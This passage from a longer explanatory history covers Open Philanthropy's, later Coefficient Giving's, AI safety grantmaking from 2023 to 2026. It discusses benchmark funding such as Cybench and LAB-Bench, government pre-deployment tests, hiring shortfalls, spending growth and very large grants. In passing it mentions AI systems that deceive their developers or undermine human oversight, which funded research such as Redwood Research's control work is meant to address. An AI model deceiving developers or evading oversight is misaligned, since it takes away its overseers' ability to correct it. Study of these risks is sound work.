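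The two grants came to about 6% of what Open Philanthropy spent through the call, but the problem behind the complaint extends beyond them. Testing a model with a clumsy agent can make the model look weaker than it is, so people who build benchmarks have a reason to build good agents too. Open Philanthropy knew this and allowed incidental improvements to agents, though its staff said at a November 2023 webinar that most of the effort should go into measurement.

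Zhang and colleagues, for example, published Cybench's agent as well as its tasks, and conceded that this might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents. They argued that similar tools were already public, that regulators needed evidence, and that the agents of the time could not complete difficult tasks. Agents soon became able to complete such tasks, but nobody has shown how much Cybench contributed to that, if at all.

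### What the grants produced

Open Philanthropy closed the call for studies and forecasts on 3 May 2024 after granting $2 million, including a grant for a panel of experts to forecast AI's abilities and economic effects. It closed the benchmark call on 26 July 2024 after granting $25 million. By March 2025, Open Philanthropy had reported that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of the benchmarks to check whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics.

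The best-documented uses are in tests that governments ran before companies released new models. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes one of these, which the two countries' AI safety institutes ran jointly. For the biology tests, US AISI (2024) used LAB-Bench, another benchmark from the call, which covers practical skills such as searching the literature, fixing laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) include LAB-Bench again in their December report on OpenAI's o1. According to Coefficient Giving, the institutes also used Cybench on both models.

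LAB-Bench began to become too easy for AI models almost immediately. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human experts in two of the five categories tested. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 models were near the maximum or above human level in several categories, although they still found it hard to look things up in specialised databases.

They also explain that the original was easier than real research because it used multiple-choice questions and often included the relevant figure or DNA sequence. The new version has more than 1,900 tasks, and models have to write their own answers and often find the right paper or file first. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and type of task. A high score on the old version was therefore weaker evidence of useful laboratory skill than it seemed. Even the new version leaves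 out physical laboratory work and projects that last for weeks.

Cybench lasted a little longer. *Section 3*, an online summary of the hacking tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, with a different setup, so these rates are only roughly comparable with the 17.5% from 2024. But within about 20 months, a benchmark whose hardest task had taken the fastest human team a day was no longer useful for distinguishing the best models. Anthropic considers it no longer informative enough about frontier models. Its summary of the hacking abilities of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, cites newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

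Cybench worked as an early warning for a while, because it recorded a very fast rise in skill. It was less successful at bringing sceptics and worried experts together, which was the aim of the call. When Open Philanthropy asked for new capability tests in early 2025, it still described experts as disagreeing widely about what AI would soon be able to do.

### The later calls

The July 2024 call on AI governance was broader than the benchmark call. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists six subject areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, policies for leading AI companies, international agreements, law, and analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe. Applicants could seek funding for research, training programmes, events or the general running costs of an established organisation. A first grant was usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.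 Open Philanthropy could also pass strong applications to more than 20 other philanthropists, and it hoped to keep the call open indefinitely.

The call for capability evaluations in early 2025 replaced the benchmark call and corrected some of its weaknesses. Open Philanthropy now required every benchmark to address a specific route to catastrophe, such as automated AI research, cyberattacks or AI systems that undermine human oversight. It wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts and probably take them days, whereas the earlier call had asked for tasks that would take a typical expert a few hours. It also wanted a strong result to be compelling evidence that a model can cause serious harm, because most existing tests could at best show that a model cannot. A continuous scale, one of the three priorities in 2023, was now only desirable.

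The purpose had also changed. Some AI companies had promised to take precautions if their models crossed certain thresholds of ability, and those promises depended on reliable tests. So Open Philanthropy invited research on how to predict and interpret test results, and on how outside testers could examine a model without making it easier to steal. It also asked for guidance on how to publish results without encouraging developers to pursue dangerous abilities, a concern close to the objection Cotra had considered in 2023.

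The technical safety call, also in early 2025, was the largest. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if it received enough good applications. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on technical safety lists 21 research areas. These include attacking models to find their weaknesses, studying deception, looking inside models, and developing theories of how AI systems behave. Staff marked the areas they most wanted to fund and those where they would be hardest to convince.

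They also made it easy to apply. Applicants first sent a 300-word summary, which staff expected to answer within two weeks. Staff encouraged people to send one even if they were unsure they would accept a grant. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing to a new research organisation. The call was partly meant to test how many researchers wanted funding. It closed on 15 April 2025. Applicants whom staff had asked to revise their proposals had three more months, as did late applicants, who faced a higher bar.

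Open calls mostly attract projects that somebody already wants to do, and they still needed a lot of staff time because a grantmaker had to judge each project. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of technical topics leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, so good ideas in other areas were harder to get funded. On 25 January 2026 Coefficient Giving closed the governance call, although it expected to give more to AI governance that year. It wanted staff to spend more time finding important gaps and getting projects started to fill them, in line with its aim of more proactive grantmaking across the organisation in 2026.

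## Hiring grantmakers and raising AI safety spending

By 2024 Open Philanthropy had more promising opportunities to reduce global catastrophic risks (GCRs) than its staff could pursue, which Berger blames on slow hiring. Between 2019 and 2022, GCR grantmaking grew more than sevenfold while the number of GCR program staff only doubled, so each staff member handled about 3.5 times as much money on average.

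Some of that rise is healthy, since a $5 million grant does not take ten times as long to assess as a $500,000 one. GCR giving was flat in 2023, which is slightly better evidence of a shortage, though the pause after FTX and the higher bar also held giving down.

Berger was especially worried about senior staff. Until January 2024, the four most senior GCR program leaders had all worked at Open Philanthropy for at least five years, and three of them for at least eight. He credited this to Karnofsky's early recruiting, but also saw it as a sign that others had had too few chances to lead. He also nearly missed the chance to recruit Lempel, because he didn't know Lempel was thinking about his next job until Luke Muehlhauser, one of the lead GCR grantmakers, told him.

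Open Philanthropy was already addressing this through a joint hiring round for more than 20 roles across its GCR teams, which opened on 29 September 2023. Cotra's forum post *New roles on my team* describes the round, and her technical safety team added three more roles within two weeks. By the time of the review, the round was almost over. Berger feared that most of the expected 10 to 15 hires would be junior, because the field had had few funders and so had few experienced people. He therefore planned to recruit more senior people and prepare existing staff for bigger jobs, while Lempel worked on the GCR strategy.

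### The delay on lead exposure

Berger describes a similar failure in global health. About half of all children in low- and middle-income countries have enough lead in their blood for the World Health Organization to recommend action. Open Philanthropy had considered working on the problem since 2019, and it commissioned a report that the research group Rethink Priorities published in 2021. But GiveWell was already making grants on lead, so Open Philanthropy left the problem to them for the time being.

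In July 2022 James Snowden, who had led GiveWell's work on lead, moved to Open Philanthropy and agreed to bring that work with him. His new colleagues spent the next nine months studying the harm lead does, comparing it with other public health problems and considering how to staff the work. In March 2023 they were about to advertise for someone to run it, but they held off because Open Philanthropy was still deciding how to divide its money between GHW and GCR. Open Philanthropy gave the lead work its own budget six months later.

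Open Philanthropy started work in earnest two and a half years after the report and made only three lead grants in the meantime. Berger thinks each decision seemed reasonable by itself. He concludes that staff should fund the best opportunities they see while they keep investigating, even if they may have to cut back later.

This lesson only partly applies to AI. A grant to remove lead from spices is unlikely to make the problem worse, whereas Cotra had to consider whether her benchmarks would speed up the development of dangerous AI. But delaying AI safety funding could also do more harm than delaying lead funding, if powerful systems arrive first.

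### Was doubling too cautious?

A commenter on Open Philanthropy's forum post of the review called the plan to double GCR spending "far too conservative" for AI. The commenter guessed that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year, so doubling would bring it to at most $300 million. The commenter also assumed that the funders could spend more than $20 billion in total, which would make these sums less than 1% and less than 2% of the available money.

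The commenter compared this with forecasts of AI timelines and existential risk. Many of the people who had thought hardest about timelines expected AI to match human abilities within ten years, and a good number expected it within five. In estimates of existential risk, AI often made up more than half of the total. In *The Precipice*, for example, AI accounts for about 10 percentage points of a total risk of roughly 17% over the next century.

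At $300 million a year, $20 billion would last more than 65 years, even without investment returns. The same fortune also had to pay for global health, animal welfare and biosecurity. But even if only half of it were available for AI, $300 million a year would be 3% of that half, which is slow for anyone who expects the decisive period to end within a decade.

An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that spending was low mainly because the organization lacked staff. Despite much effort, it was not finding as many qualified candidates for AI roles as it wanted. A commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy could also give away more dollars per hour of staff time.

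A funder can do that by making larger grants to groups it already trusts, checking each grant less, or letting other people choose some of the grants. All three weaken its control over where the money goes, and Berger wanted to avoid the careless spending of the FTX years. More money would also not help if there were few good projects to fund. In a later forum comment, Favaloro, who was then building a new technical safety team at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical work. But he added that staff who looked for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding.

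### Results in 2024 and 2025

Open Philanthropy's staff grew from just over 100 to nearly 150 during 2024, though the next annual review does not give the number of new staff who worked on GCR. The organisation looked outside for a senior person with long experience in technical AI safety to lead its grants in that field, one of its most important jobs, but did not find one. Cotra wanted to concentrate on tracking AI progress, so Peter Favaloro, an existing employee who had worked with Berger on the GHW bar, took over late in the year.

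In March 2025 Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, about half of it to benchmarks for LLM agents, and that this pace was "too slow". He attributed the delay partly to the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people. He also wrote that his colleagues, disappointed by earlier technical grants, had been slow to notice that better AI models were making this research more useful. Researchers could use these models to test predictions about dangerous behaviour that had once been purely theoretical.

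The second reason makes the staff reply on the forum look incomplete. Open Philanthropy was short of grantmakers, but it had also underrated the work they would have funded, and more recruiting would not have corrected that mistake. Berger thought the organisation had probably also been too slow to hire for information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft. It had recognised the problem early, but for several years nobody on its staff was clearly in charge of it.

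By March 2025, only Berger and Oehlsen remained from the leadership team he had introduced a year earlier, and Lempel was no longer on it. Oehlsen had become president. She took over biosecurity in mid-2024 and AI in March 2025, so the two people most responsible for GCR had both spent most of their time at Open Philanthropy on GHW. Some parts of the organisation still had no clear written strategy, and Berger promised updated strategies for each division during 2025.

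Berger reports in his March 2026 letter that Coefficient Giving increased its spending on technical safety from $46 million in 2024, slightly less than in 2023, to $157 million in 2025. Much of this growth came from the big technical safety call. The team made more than 200 grants in 2025, averaging less than $800,000 each, and changed the approval process for the call to move faster.

### Did GCR spending double?

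Giving to technical safety research more than tripled in one year, but it was a small part of Open Philanthropy's total spending on catastrophic risks, which the review's goal covered. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* provided broader figures in September 2026.

| Money committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
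| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

If the first row includes all the technical safety grants, the rest of the row grew about 60% between 2024 and 2025, from $122 million to $194 million. Technical safety grants therefore grew much faster than the row as a whole.

The published figures don't show exactly whether AI safety spending doubled. Coefficient Giving does not mention AI governance in its description of the AI figures, so they may leave out a large part of the work. It also has not published comparable totals for 2022 or 2023, the baseline years for measuring a doubling.

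Still, the 2026 figures total at least $1.15 billion. The starting figure would have to be above $575 million for that not to be a doubling, and $575 million is about three quarters of what Open Philanthropy gave to all causes in 2023. Through 2022, only about 30% of Open Philanthropy's funding had gone to GCR. If the AI forecast for 2026 holds, Coefficient Giving will have comfortably more than doubled its GCR commitments within three years of the review.

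It is much less clear whether GCR spending doubled by 2025. If GCR received 30% of the roughly $750 million given in 2023, doubling would have meant going from $225 million to $450 million. The two rows total $416 million for 2025, so the answer depends on how much governance work they omit.

The totals in the table are also commitments, which grantees may spend over several years, so annual spending will rise more slowly than the table suggests. They don't show whether Open Philanthropy kept to its higher bar.

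### Established grantees or new organisations

As late as March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because grantmakers had to choose between giving more to existing grantees and helping to start new organisations. A new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar at first, but it may be able to use much more money later. He said he would accept slower growth in 2026 if it allowed more in 2027 and 2028.

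Berger's letter gives an example of such a bet succeeding. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer program for would-be AI safety researchers, which some students were running as a side project. Its first cohort had five fellows. The program, now called MATS, trains cohorts of around 100 and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife works there. The example supports funding small groups early. It is weaker evidence that a funder can choose a gap and recruit someone to fill it, because the students already had the idea.

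Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people across the organisation in 2026. It had just lost Cotra and two other long-serving AI strategists, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith. Some of the people it wanted to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies and thought that safety work there would do as much good. Berger did not plan to match those salaries but was considering raising pay.

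### The argument about grantmakers returns

In May 2026, Muehlhauser publicly appealed for applicants in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually sit unspent for another year, yet Coefficient Giving often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned. In March 2026, Hazell had estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work.

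More than 1,500 people applied, according to a rejection email that one of them posted, so Coefficient Giving had many applicants but too few who met its standard. Several commenters asked why it did not lower that standard. Muehlhauser answered that managers' time was scarce too. His team had successfully hired people straight from university, but it could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers. In 2024, Berger had worried about the same imbalance between junior staff and experienced managers.

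The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that money had to go unspent. He could name five organisations that he thought would each use another $10 million well. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had brought in temporary assessors, sometimes including him, who directed millions of dollars after a month or two of work. His argument was a more detailed version of the 2024 argument for giving more per hour of staff time.

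Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might have a funding gap because it wanted a wider range of donors, because its next project fell below the bar, or because his staff had not had time to look at it again. The last reason supports both sides, since a quicker check would also close the gap. He added that new staff, at least on his team, would spend much of their time working out what the field lacked and finding founders to provide it, which takes much longer than answering applications.

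Another commenter, Aaron Scher, thought the value of more grantmakers depended on whether this kind of active search works, and he wanted to see evidence. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* gives a reason to try it, which is that staff receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see. Its examples include AI policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI models from theft. These gaps do not prove that founders recruited by a funder will succeed, and most of the organisations whose results could show whether they do are too new to judge.

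### Larger grants and faster decisions

By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was giving far more per hour of staff time. A typical grant needed the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who had investigated it. Staff had shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above the bar for funding. They approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He was founding an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. In August, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025.

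Much of the increase came from very large grants. Most of the organisation's GCR grants above $20 million date from 2026. The largest for AI safety was $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does theoretical and experimental research on making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. That grant was slightly larger than the entire 2025 technical safety budget, which staff had divided into more than 200 grants.

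According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain, while the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution will spend the money on researchers, whom it pays well above the usual rates in universities and charities, and on computing, including AI systems that do part of the research. It will also pass a small amount on to other groups. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The conditions limit Coefficient Giving's losses if Resolution cannot grow as planned, but the bet is still unusually concentrated because Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder.

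Existing grantees also received more. Staff recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to deceive their developers. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, was to get $68 million over three years, more than double its support in the previous four. Coefficient Giving had managed both to hire grantmakers and to raise AI safety spending, goals that Berger had seen as competing in March, in part because each decision now took less time. It will take years to find out whether the faster grants are as good as the slower ones.

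In the same month, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a search for more founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations. Staff are adding talent scouts, pitch days and a reward for anyone who refers a successful founder. They hope to recruit many of these founders from the leading AI companies. Staff time was still the main limit on the organisation's work.

### Money from the AI companies

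Coefficient Giving is hurrying partly because it expects much more money to arrive. In the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could lead to about $40 billion a year in new giving, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Coefficient Giving itself was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Its staff want to build new organisations before the new donors appear, because those organisations need time to hire and plan.

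The $40 billion estimate assumes that donors will have about $400 billion set aside for charity and spend 10% of it each year. At a public discussion in July, which Asterisk published as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger cautioned that both numbers were very uncertain because they depended on the value of two volatile companies. He expected well under half of the money to follow the advice of existing organisations such as his. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich noted that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, $400 billion would produce $6 billion a year. Reich also thought the estimate could be too low if donors who expect AI to transform the world soon decide to spend before it does.

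Some of the wealth has since become easier to give away. By November 2026 Anthropic had completed a record listing. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Later that month, Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen to the field if the value of the leading AI companies fell by about 80%. He suspected that Moskovitz's fortune was also heavily exposed to AI, so the field's largest current funder and its hoped-for new donors could lose money at the same time. One person he consulted thought this might matter less than it seems, because slower AI progress would also make the funding less urgent.
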